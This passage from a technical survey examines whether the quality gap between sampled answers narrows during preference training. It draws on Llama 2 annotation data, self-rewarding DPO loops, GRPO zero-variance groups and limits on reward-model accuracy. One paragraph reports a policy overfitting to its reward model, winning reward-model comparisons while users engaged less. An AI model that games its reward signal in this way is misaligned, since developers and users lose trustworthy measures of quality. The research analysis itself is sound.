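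The same pattern is stronger in live conversations, in which annotators chatted with a character and judged its replies as they went. The September model's accuracy on later batches was 50% to 51%, close to chance. The December model's accuracy was 64.4% on the September batch and 66.9% on the December batch, and slightly lower on one of the batches in between. This is distribution shift, and the table shows no sign that the quality gaps between samples narrowed.

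The record from Nie and colleagues does not rule out narrowing between the policy's own samples. They obtained alternative replies by sampling from a pool of models or by rewriting replies with expert-designed prompts. Either method can produce wide gaps even if the current policy's own replies are close in quality. They also filtered pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, and monitored prompt difficulty to keep a challenging mix. They believe the batches worked well together because their annotation guidelines changed little.

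OpenAI's final reward models had learned from pairs written by smaller policies, which were trained against earlier reward models. They had not seen summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model, so distribution shift may explain part of their fall in accuracy on those summaries. Distribution shift is a less likely explanation for Anthropic's result because the reward model had trained on data from all three sets, including the online one.

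### Labellers' ratings in the Llama projects

For Llama 2 (2023), Meta asked annotators to choose the better of two answers and rate how much better it was on a four-point scale. They made 1,418,091 comparisons over 14 weekly batches. The share of pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose strongly over time, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta published these shares only as a chart. It attributed the change to improvements in the models, since it is hard to choose between two answers of equally high quality.

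This is the most direct report of labellers experiencing the narrowing, but an annotator might choose the lowest rating either because they judge two answers to be almost equally good or because they cannot tell which of two technical explanations is correct. Meta's reward models were also barely better than chance on pairs with this rating, which is consistent with either reason.

Several other things changed during the 14 weeks.

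| Batch | Comparisons | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens per answer | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 159 | 547 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 163 | 604 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 230 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 259 | 1,008 |

The last batch was about 45 times as large as the first. Meta kept adding annotators, while the existing ones became more familiar with the work. The average answer became more than 60% longer, and the average example, which includes the earlier conversation, nearly doubled in length. The developers deliberately collected more conversations with several turns, although the average number of turns ended about where it began. The batches also mix helpfulness and safety comparisons, so a change in their proportions could have affected the ratings.

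Meta deliberately made the prompts harder over time, first asking annotators for fairly simple prompts, then for more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. To track this change, the developers used a reward model to score sampled answers to the prompts from each batch. Both the median and the highest scores declined over time, which the developers took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder.

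Once a policy handles easy prompts reliably, harder ones can widen the gap between its samples, so Meta's curriculum may have slowed the narrowing, at least at first. Prompts that the policy almost always gets wrong would instead narrow the gap. Labellers may also find it harder to recognise the right answer to a difficult prompt, and would then choose "unsure" more often even as the true gap widened.

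Meta paired answers from different model variants, so the quality gap also depended on how much each new version improved on the last. The developers used each new version alongside the previous one in the next round of annotation, partly to check that it was no worse.

Meta also varied the sampling temperature, whose effect changed with training. When the developers drew between 10 and 100 answers from a model trained with human feedback and kept the highest-scoring one, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best. They concluded that the temperature needs readjusting as training proceeds. A higher temperature makes answers more varied and can widen the quality gap between them, but because its effect changes, two batches sampled at the same temperature would not necessarily be equally varied.

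Meta kept much of this design for Llama 3 (2024), which went through six rounds of preference training. The two answers in each comparison again came from two different models, and annotators wrote harder prompts as the model improved. Meta also discarded comparisons in which the answers were too similar. These choices make it hard to tell from the training data how the quality gap between one model's samples changed.

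### Other changes that can look like narrowing

New annotators alone could produce a pattern like Llama 2's. Suppose experienced annotators rate 20% of pairs as "unsure" and newcomers rate 40% of similar pairs that way. If newcomers go from doing none of the work to three-quarters of it, the overall "unsure" share rises from 20% to 35%, even though the answers have not changed. If newcomers were instead more confident than experienced annotators, the share would fall. Gaining experience could also move the share in either direction, by making annotators better at spotting differences or more aware of how often they cannot judge.

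Labellers' expectations can also shift. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found smaller differences between their models, measured by crowdworkers' choices, than in an earlier experiment. They think the main reason was a change in how they sampled answers, but they also mention that the pool of crowdworkers had changed and that the workers had become used to better models. Someone who sees mostly good answers might overlook small improvements or become more critical of small flaws.

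Longer answers can widen or narrow the gap, depending on how people judge them. If an answer consists of independent parts that vary equally in quality, the variance of their average quality is inversely proportional to the number of parts. If labellers judge that average, answers that grow from 159 to 259 tokens, with parts of constant length, would have about 39% less variance in quality. If labellers instead add up the quality of the parts, the variance would grow by about 63%. A longer answer also takes more time to check, so labellers are more likely to miss an error in it.

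Pairing answers from different versions may have little effect on the gap if each version is only slightly better than the last. In the early stages of the *CharacterFlywheel* project, people preferred each new version to the one before in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.5% win rate corresponds to an average reward difference of about 0.1, which adds only about 0.01 to the expected squared gap. This is negligible unless each version's own answers are almost identical in quality.

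The same comparisons show why a reward model's scores cannot simply replace human judgements of the gap. The project's reward models scored the new versions higher in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, a clearer advantage than people gave them. One later version won 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% according to the one trained on internal conversations. Users' depth of engagement with that version fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model.

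To separate these causes, developers could set aside a fixed group of prompts and sample two answers to each from every successive policy at a stated temperature. The same labellers could then judge old and new pairs in random order, without knowing which policy produced them. Having the labellers judge some pairs again later would show whether their judgements had changed.

OpenAI's analysis of summaries comes closest to this design. It compares two models of equal size on one task, with pairs from a single policy, the same temperature and a strict limit on length. But it covers only the step from a supervised model to one trained with human feedback. The gap may have narrowed at that step because training removed the worst summaries, and further rounds need not have the same effect. Anthropic's and Llama 2's records cover more stages of training, but with much less control over what else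 changed.

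## Experiments in automated training loops

Developers' records are not enough to determine whether the answers or the judging changed. When software does the judging, researchers can score answers from every round with one fixed model or check them against known solutions. They can also change how a training loop builds its preference pairs and see whether the policy improves more.

### Self-rewarding training

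In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, one language model both writes the answers and judges them. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied this loop in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with good answers and on 1,871 worked examples of judging.

In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt in a new batch. It then grades its own answers on a five-point scale, adding one point if the answer is relevant, another if it covers a substantial part of the question, and so on. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the trained model starts the next round.

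A judge that changes every round cannot measure how the gap changes, so Wang and colleagues had a fixed outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the pairs on the same scale. Over four rounds, the average score difference between chosen and rejected answers fell to about a ninth of its starting value. The network's internal representations of the two answers, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings, also became more alike.

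A ninefold fall is steep, since four rounds of ideal best-of-four selection shrink the standard deviation of normally distributed rewards only about 2.6-fold. The true gap may still have shrunk ninefold, because rewards with a hard upper limit can narrow faster and DPO does not imitate the selected answers exactly. But the judging could also have exaggerated the fall.

A five-point scale can't measure improvement beyond 5. If the chosen answer deserves a 4 and the rejected one a 3, and training improves both by two points, they are still one point apart in quality, but the judge gives both a 5, so the measured gap is zero. Wang and colleagues mention that the model's answers tended to get consistently high scores as it improved.

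The gap also depends on the model's own judging, because the model chose which answers to pair. Suppose its scores and GPT-4o-mini's are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and the answers to a prompt have standard deviation s on GPT-4o-mini's scale. If the model picks its best and worst of seven answers, the average gap on GPT-4o-mini's scale will be about 2.7ρs. A ninefold fall in the gap could therefore come from a threefold fall in the spread of quality and a threefold fall in the correlation.

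If the model gave most of its answers top marks, it would choose among them almost at random, and the correlation would fall. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that grades bunched at the top in this way when language models graded their own solutions to mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The most common grade was 10 for every model whose grades they plotted.

### What the DPO gradient depends on

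Wang and colleagues argue that convergence between chosen and rejected answers eventually stops training altogether. Their argument starts from the gradient of the DPO loss for one pair:

∇L = −β · (1 − σ(r̂)) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)].

Here r̂ is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards, which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the chosen answer. The factor 1 − σ(r̂) shrinks the update once the policy has learned the preference. The bracket gives the direction of the update, which makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable.

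Their theorem limits the size of the bracket:

‖∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)‖ ≤ C · ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖,

where h is an answer's representation and C is a finite number that depends on the pair. If the two representations converge while C stays bounded, the update shrinks to zero.

This bound depends on how similar the two samples' representations are, not on how close they are in quality. It allows a large update for the rhyming poem and the mnemonic even if they are equally good. It may force a small update for two poems that differ only in the order of nitrogen and oxygen, even though one is clearly better.

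The proof also simplifies how language models work. It treats answers as points in a continuous space, although text is discrete. It differentiates with respect to the model's weights as if the map from text to representation were fixed, although the weights determine that map. C can also differ between pairs and rounds, so a finite C for each pair does not ensure that updates vanish over training. The theorem makes it plausible that DPO learns little from near-paraphrases, but it doesn't prove that a self-rewarding loop must stall.

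A small quality gap does not directly change the gradient from a single pair, because DPO uses only which answer won, not by how much. At the start of a round the policy equals its reference model, so r̂ is zero and the factor 1 − σ(r̂) is one half for every pair. The gap matters because it affects how often the judge picks the better answer. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the expected first update towards the better answer is 2σ(Δ) − 1 times what it would be if every label were correct. This factor is 0.46 for a gap of 1 and 0.10 for a gap of 0.2, where wrong labels cancel most of the effect of right ones.

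### Changing where the answers come from

The model kept improving through four rounds of the self-rewarding loop. Wang and colleagues tested each version on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose from 6.0% before the first round to 19.7% after the fourth. The gains were about 5 points in each of the first two rounds, then 1.4 and 2.6 points in the last two. A weakening signal would slow progress in this way, but most training methods have diminishing returns for other reasons as well.

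A better test is to widen the gap deliberately. Wang and colleagues propose a remedy in which the current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them. The chosen answer is the current model's best. The rejected answer is the initial model's worst if it scores lower than the current model's worst. This keeps the rejected answers from improving along with the current model.

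DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these outscores the chosen answer, it becomes the new chosen answer. The current model then trains on the revised pairs to produce the next round's model. Because this method needs two DPO runs per round, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Their method reached a win rate of 29.44%, against 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding, and GPT-4o-mini's scores confirmed that it kept the quality gap wider.

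The remedy was also tested without the future model. This comparison is cleaner because both versions ran for four rounds, with one DPO run per round, and differed only in where the rejected answers could come from.

| Source of rejected answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Current or initial model | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |

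In the first round the current model is the initial model, so the two versions perform about equally well, as expected. The advantage grows to about 4 points in the second round and 10 in the third, as the current model moves away from the initial one. This is good evidence that the source of the rejected answers matters. The future model seems to have contributed little to the final result, since the full remedy did only slightly better with the same number of DPO runs.

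It is harder to show that the wider quality gap caused the improvement, because the remedy changed several other things:

- **The number of candidates.** Choosing the worst of 14 answers instead of the worst of seven widens the gap by about 13% for normally distributed scores, even if all the answers come from the same model.
- **Differences in content.** Answers from the initial model differ from the current model's in style as well as quality. By the theorem above, less similar pairs allow larger updates whatever their quality gap.
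- **Length.** The initial model's answers were shorter than those of the trained models, so these pairs may have taught the policy to write more. The remedy's final answers were about 10% longer than those from ordinary self-rewarding.

AlpacaEval also reports a length-corrected win rate, and on this measure the remedy still led by 27.9% to 19.9%. That lead nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own judgements with those of Auto-J, a separate 13-billion-parameter judge. The remedy then finished with a length-corrected rate of 19.9%, against 19.6% for ordinary pairs, although its raw win rate was still higher, at 35.4% against 28.9%. Its length-corrected rate had been 26.6% one round earlier, so the last round seems to have added length more than quality.

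Results with other models varied too. The remedy nearly doubled Qwen2.5-7B's raw win rate, from 18.1% to 35.9%, but raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's only from 32.9% to 33.7%. Wang and colleagues measured the shrinking quality gap only for the 8-billion-parameter model. The gap may have shrunk less for the larger model, or this may have done less harm.

Taking the two answers from different sources is not enough. In a variant of the SPIN method, the chosen answer always came from an existing dataset and the rejected one was the model's own lowest-scoring answer. This variant's win rate never exceeded 7.2%. Wang and colleagues think that fixed chosen answers limit how far the model can improve, because once it writes better answers than the dataset contains, training on such pairs would make it worse.

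Two other methods from 2025 widen the pool less drastically. DIVE, built for mathematical reasoning, enlarges the pool of sampled solutions and selects pairs for diversity as well as quality. Mutual-Taught updates the reward model along with the policy, using new pairs in which the rejected answer comes from before a policy update and the chosen answer from after it. Those pairs have a wide quality gap only if the update greatly improved the policy.

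### Four rounds with a simulated human judge

Wolf and colleagues kept the judge fixed, whereas in a self-rewarding loop it changes along with the policy. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers, comparing pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions each round. A much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, learned from these comparisons and then guided the training of a 410-million-parameter policy.

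In the fourth round, policies trained with a reward model that used only the newest pairs clearly did better than first-round policies, especially after long optimisation. The number of labels per reward model stayed the same and every policy restarted from the same initial model, so the later pairs were still different enough to be informative. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked better still, although it also gave the reward model up to four times as much data.

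The smaller gains after the third round may have come partly from the small reward model's closer agreement with the fixed judge, which left less to correct. Wolf and colleagues measured this agreement by comparing whole distributions of scores. In every round, agreement improved at first, then worsened as the policy moved far from its starting point. They tracked average and overall scores rather than the gap within each pair, so it is unclear whether the slowdown reflects a narrowing of that gap. A larger reward model raised performance, which suggests that the small model's limited capacity contributed to the slowdown.

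Repeated training can evidently make a policy's answers more alike without making them good. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, results were much worse, and the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's falling entropy, or narrower range of answers.

The algorithm computes each label directly from the fixed judge's scores. Such a judge can order two answers correctly however close they are, but human labellers would make more mistakes on close pairs. The experiment can therefore miss the main harm that narrow quality gaps would do to human data.

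### Models that filter their own mathematics

When problems have known answers, researchers can measure how much the quality of a model's solutions varies without relying on a judge. Song and colleagues studied a training loop in which a model writes many solutions to each problem, checks each one itself, and trains on those it accepts. They used the correct answers to evaluate the results. Most of these runs used Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

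The "gap" in their title is not the quality gap between two answers. It is the generation-verification gap, the accuracy of the solutions that the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its solutions. The two are closely related, though. Suppose that a solution to some problem is right with probability p, and that the model accepts right solutions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Then

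generation-verification gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The term p(1 − p) is the within-prompt reward variance, and a − b measures how well the model distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. The generation-verification gap is zero if either term is zero, so a vanishing gap alone could mean either that the solutions became equally good or that the model became unable to distinguish them.

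When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a short justification before each verdict, the gap started at about 4 percentage points and fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Models of other sizes levelled off at a similar rate. On the harder MATH problems, the fall took about four rounds. A quicker method of checking uses only the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct". With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap started at about 7 points and was nearly gone after one round. Song and colleagues found that the quicker method pushes accuracy on individual problems to extremes, whereas written justifications slightly improve accuracy on most problems.

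Song and colleagues also held the checker fixed and varied the model that wrote the solutions. The generation-verification gap was smaller for more capable models, which they attributed to errors that are harder to detect. By the formula above, the gap can also shrink because a capable model's solutions vary less when p is already high.

To see whether the solutions became less diverse, Song and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k solutions is right. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k.

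| | Chance of a right solution before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 60% | 90% |
| Harder problem | 5% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 32.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@64 | 98% | 50% |

The reward variance falls on both problems because the model now almost always solves one and almost always fails the other. Song and colleagues suspect that the second outcome is common, because a model that fails to recognise its rare correct solutions will train on its usual wrong ones.

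Replacing the model's judgements with the correct answers stopped pass@k from falling at large k. Pass@k still fell when a 72-billion-parameter model checked the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions, because even the stronger checker sometimes accepted wrong ones. The loss of rare right answers therefore came from errors in judging rather than from repeated selection itself.

Pass@k can stay stable while the quality gap shrinks. With perfect selection, the model would eventually solve every solvable problem reliably. Pass@k would then be at its highest, but any two solutions to the same problem would earn the same reward.

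### Groups that give no update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a popular reinforcement-learning method for tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of answers, often eight. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

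Developers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all eight answers get the same reward, every numerator is zero, and so is every advantage. The group then gives no information about which answers to favour. If the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, only that penalty remains. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* that it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

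With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on how many answers in the group are right.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tracked this process in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH. After 240 steps, most answers had zero or slightly positive advantages, while wrong answers had become rarer but had large negative advantages. They call this pattern advantage contraction.

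GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the average squared advantage is 1 in every mixed group, whether one answer is wrong or four are. A group's signal therefore disappears abruptly when all its answers get the same reward, rather than fading as the gap narrows. Under GRPO, narrowing shows up mainly as a growing share of zero-variance groups.

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted zero-variance groups during an ordinary GRPO run on MATH with eight answers per prompt. Of 16,882 recorded training steps, 58.8% produced such a group. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. These groups contained more than 46 million tokens of generated text.

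These figures show that wasted groups are common, but they are weaker evidence that training narrows the gap. More than half the groups already had no contrast in the early stage, and that share then rose by only 8 percentage points, nearly all of it before the late stage.

Hu and colleagues found a larger change when they trained agents to operate a phone's interface. The share of answers with advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% near the start of training to 48% later. They explain that, in many situations, the policy increasingly tended to choose the same action every time.

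A policy whose answers still vary can also produce zero-variance groups by chance, more often when the groups are small. If each answer is independently right with probability p, all the answers in a group of eight get the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance of a right answer | Chance that two answers differ | Chance that all eight agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
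| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

At p = 0.9, 43% of groups of eight give no update, while about 19% of groups of 16 would give none. The shares of groups without an update are not directly comparable between runs with different group sizes.

### All right or all wrong

The last table is symmetrical, so the share of zero-variance groups cannot show whether the policy is succeeding or failing. Suppose training raises the chance of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.99 on an easy problem and from 0.01 to 0.1 on a hard one. The share rises from 43% to 92% on the easy problem and falls from 92% to 43% on the hard one. The average share stays the same even though the policy improved a lot on both.

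A rise in the share of groups whose answers are all right or all wrong could likewise reflect progress or decline. If we assume for simplicity that all the problems in the run by Yu and colleagues were equally difficult, the rise from 53.6% to 61.8% would fit either an increase in p, the probability of a correct answer, from 0.925 to 0.942, or a decrease from 0.075 to 0.058. Their log does not separate all-right groups from all-wrong ones, and only an increase in all-right groups would suggest that answers were becoming equally good.

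Groups in which every answer is correct are a particular problem for strong models on older datasets. In *Too Correct to Learn*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already solved 82.5% of MATH test problems on the first try. To restore variance in the rewards, they sampled half of each group normally. For the other half, the model sampled normally at first, then chose among its few most probable next tokens with equal probability. Any difference between the two halves' average rewards adds to the variance of the whole group.

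Suppose a group has eight answers, four ordinary and four unusual. If the ordinary answers are always right and each unusual answer is right 90% of the time, about 34% of groups will contain at least one wrong answer and so regain a signal. The method restores contrast partly by making the policy's answers worse, much as Wang and colleagues did by bringing back the initial model. Liang and colleagues suggest that differences in reasoning help even when every answer is right, but such a group still produces no update under the advantage formula.

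After training, the model solved 90.8% of the MATH problems on the first try, compared with 86.4% for ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition, it scored 41.7%, compared with 26.6%. These gains may not come entirely from the restored variance, because the unusual sampling also exposed the policy to different lines of reasoning. Its solutions grew to over 1,800 tokens at their longest, while those from ordinary GRPO levelled off at about 1,200.

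All-wrong groups arise when a problem is too hard for the model. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight samples has only about an 8% chance of containing a right answer, so GRPO rarely has a success to reinforce. Zhou, Lu and colleagues found that easy problems soon stopped contributing to training, while performance on hard ones improved slowly because the model rarely solved them. They also found that the model became very confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Two wrong answers can therefore become more alike while the problem remains unsolved.

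*COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that for small models, most groups of sampled answers are all wrong. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups that are all right or all wrong and samples others to replace them. COPO instead keeps these groups and compares the average reward on each prompt with the batch average. An all-wrong group then gets a negative advantage, but the comparison cannot identify which of its answers came closest to being right.

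### From right-or-wrong rewards to human preferences

Right-or-wrong rewards remove uncertainty about the judge, but they allow only two outcomes when comparing answers: the same reward or the maximum difference. As a policy approaches perfect accuracy, fewer pairs differ, but the gap within those pairs stays the same size. With human preferences, every gap could instead shrink a little, which would make each comparison harder. Experiments with right-or-wrong rewards therefore show how often the gap disappears, but not how quickly human judgements become less reliable as it shrinks.

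They also have a built-in upper limit. Even when every solution is correct, a person could still prefer a clear proof to a clumsy one, and a policy might keep improving on such qualities for many more rounds. Essays and advice have even less of an obvious limit.

The form of the reward also affects the measured narrowing. In the phone experiments, taps could earn partial credit based on their distance from the target, and their rewards were widely spread. Rewards for actions such as pressing the back button clustered near 0 and 1. A coarse reward can therefore produce many zero-variance groups even when a finer one would have separated the answers.

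Checking only the final answer can miss differences in the quality of the reasoning. Yu and colleagues collected a trained model's solutions to 500 MATH problems and had another language model assess each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. In solutions with a right final answer, 6.6% of the steps contained an error. In solutions with a wrong one, 51.5% of the steps were correct. A human judge might well see a clear difference between two solutions that both scored 1, or both scored 0.

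## How labeller agreement and reward-model accuracy depend on the gap

Comparing close pairs with distant ones at a single point in time can show how much harder human judgement becomes as the quality gap narrows, because the labellers, their instructions and the reward model stay the same. In studies that did this, agreement was lower, ties were more common or the reward model was less accurate when the pairs were closer in quality.

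### Agreement between labellers

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers and researchers judge some of the same pairs of summaries, then counted how often two people preferred the same summary, leaving out comparisons in which either person was indifferent.

| People compared | Hardest pairs | Easiest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers with researchers | about 65%, for the least proficient labellers | about 85%, for the most proficient labellers |
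| Researchers with each other | about 65% | about 80% |

The hardest pairs each contained two high-temperature samples from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. The easiest pairs each contained a high-temperature sample from a supervised model and a human-written summary. The first row reflects both pair difficulty and labeller skill, so the second row is better evidence that the pairs themselves matter. But the second row compares pairs from one source with pairs from two, so the 15-point difference does not measure the effect of a round of training.

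If two people each pick the better summary with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)².

Two labellers agree 80% of the time if each picks the better summary with probability p of about 0.89, and only 65% of the time if p is about 0.77. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the same gap in every pair, these values of p correspond to gaps of about 2.1 and 1.2.

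When the researchers had discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. One reader may have pointed out something the other had missed, such as the false claim about the flea drug Comfortis in one of OpenAI's sample summaries. If so, the quality gap was real and the first judgements overlooked it. But people may also agree out of deference after a discussion, even when two summaries are equally good.

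### Ties and repeated judgements

OpenAI's agreement figures omit indifferent judgements, which are probably most common on the closest pairs. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that closely matched models tied more often on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Across 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, the median tie rate was 11.4%. Among pairs with win rates between 40% and 60%, excluding ties, it was 21.1%. The correlation between the tie rate and the win rate's distance from 50% was −0.575.

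Only six pairs of models were this closely matched, and the margin describes models rather than individual answers. Two models can each win half the time because their answers are equally good, or because one is much better at programming and the other at poetry. The second case should not produce many ties, so the higher tie rate suggests that closely matched models more often give answers that a visitor cannot rank.

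Tie rates are a poor measure of further narrowing once the gap is small. Suppose a judge perceives the true gap plus a random error drawn from a logistic distribution, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is below 0.43 in either direction. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a tie option added. The tie rate is 9% at a gap of 2, 17% at a gap of 1, 20% at a gap of 0.5 and 21% at a gap of zero. As the gap shrinks from 0.5 to zero, the tie rate rises by only about one percentage point, while the accuracy of forced choices would fall from 62% to 50%.

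Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, where one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 judgements without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had first called it "slightly better".

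The sample is too small to establish a difference. Even if all 75 judgements were independent, the standard error of the 15-point difference would be about 11 points, and judgements from the same person are probably not independent. The 59% is also further above chance than it looks, because a participant who switched to "about the same" did not count as consistent. If 18% of answers were ties, as in the main data, someone answering at random would repeat a preference only 41% of the time.

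These pairs also show that two answers can differ greatly in content without producing a clear preference. For each participant, the researchers used a language model to pick the 15 pairs out of 100 in which the stored facts had changed the answer most. Participants still called many of these pairs ties and often changed their minds about others.

### Reward-model accuracy on close pairs

Touvron and colleagues broke down the accuracy of Meta's two Llama 2 reward models by how strongly annotators preferred the answer they chose.

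| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Safety model on helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

Because accuracy depends so much on the rating, a change in the mix of ratings can lower the average by itself. If the four ratings were equally common, the helpfulness model's average accuracy on helpfulness pairs would be 66%. If their shares changed to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from strongest to weakest, the average would fall to 62%, even if the model's accuracy at each rating stayed the same. In the Llama 2 project, the mix shifted toward weaker ratings over time.

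However, the table probably exaggerates the effect of the true gap, because the same annotator gave both the rating and the choice. If the true gap were exactly 1 in every pair and annotators perceived it with the random error described above, a perfect reward model would match 50% of choices when the annotator perceived almost no difference, 70% when the perceived difference was 1, and 86% when it was 3. Accuracy would rise steeply with the rating even though the true gap was the same in every pair. To avoid this problem, developers could sort pairs by one annotator's rating and test the reward model on another annotator's choices.

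Meta's training method may also have made accuracy rise more steeply with the gap. Meta trained its reward models to score two answers further apart when labellers had stated a stronger preference, and found that this improved accuracy most on clearly different answers.

How similar two responses are in content seems to affect reward-model accuracy much less than how similar they are in quality. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that includes 16,038 human choices between answers on Chatbot Arena. They reported accuracy on all of these pairs and on a subset with similar responses.

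| Predictor | All pairs | Similar responses |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 65.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 64.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 62.8% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| Simple preference for longer answers | 59.8% | 61.3% |

These reward models are from 2024, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between the two columns is still useful. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points for the predictors in the table, and sometimes rose. This fits the idea that two answers can be similar in content and still differ clearly in quality. The evidence is weak, though, because Frick and colleagues did not explain how they measured similarity, and because they excluded ties, which may have removed many of the similar pairs that people could not rank.

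### The accuracy ceiling

Even a perfect reward model cannot match every label, because labellers sometimes choose the worse answer. If a pair has gap Δ, and the reward model always ranks the better answer first, it matches the label with probability σ(|Δ|). The accuracy ceiling of a test set is the average of this probability over its pairs:

ceiling = E[σ(|Δ|)].

If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, they are always more likely to choose the better answer, so no method can predict their choices more accurately on average than predicting the better answer.

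If every pair has the same gap, we can solve for the gap that produces a given ceiling A:

Δ = ln(A/(1 − A)).

Anthropic's reward model was 74% accurate on the company's earliest set of comparisons and 67% accurate on the latest. If these accuracies were ceilings, they would correspond to gaps of about 1.05 and 0.71. A one-third reduction in the gap could therefore explain the entire decline, even if the reward model got no worse.

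This is an illustration, not an estimate of Anthropic's actual gaps. Real gaps vary from pair to pair. If they were normally distributed around zero, their average size would have to fall by 38%, from about 1.24 to 0.77, to produce the same decline.

Anthropic's reward model was also imperfect. Let p be the probability that a labeller picks the better answer in a pair, and q the probability that the reward model ranks it higher. If their errors are independent, the reward model's accuracy on that pair is

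pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

Close pairs are hard for both labellers and reward models, so a narrower gap usually lowers both labeller agreement and reward-model accuracy. If the reward model were exactly as error-prone as a labeller, a 22% reduction in the gap, from about 1.7 to 1.3, would be enough to lower its accuracy from 74% to 67%.

In practice, a reward model's errors are not fully independent of labellers' errors, because the model learns from their labels and can pick up their biases. If both favour longer answers, for example, the reward model can predict labels well while often ranking the worse answer first. The ceiling therefore limits how well a reward model can predict labellers' choices, which can differ from how well it ranks answers by quality.

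Labels from two people on each pair are enough to put bounds on the ceiling. Let a be the amount by which the more popular choice in a pair exceeds 50%, so a lies between 0 and ½. If the two people choose independently, the agreement rate A and the ceiling are

A = ½ + 2E[a²],

ceiling = ½ + E[a].

Since a is at most ½, E[a] is at least 2E[a²], so the ceiling is at least A. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the ceiling is at most ½ + √((A − ½)/2).

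Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time on OpenAI's training data, which puts the ceiling on reward-model accuracy between 72% and 83%. A reward model can predict a labeller's choice more accurately than another labeller does because it need not make random mistakes of its own.

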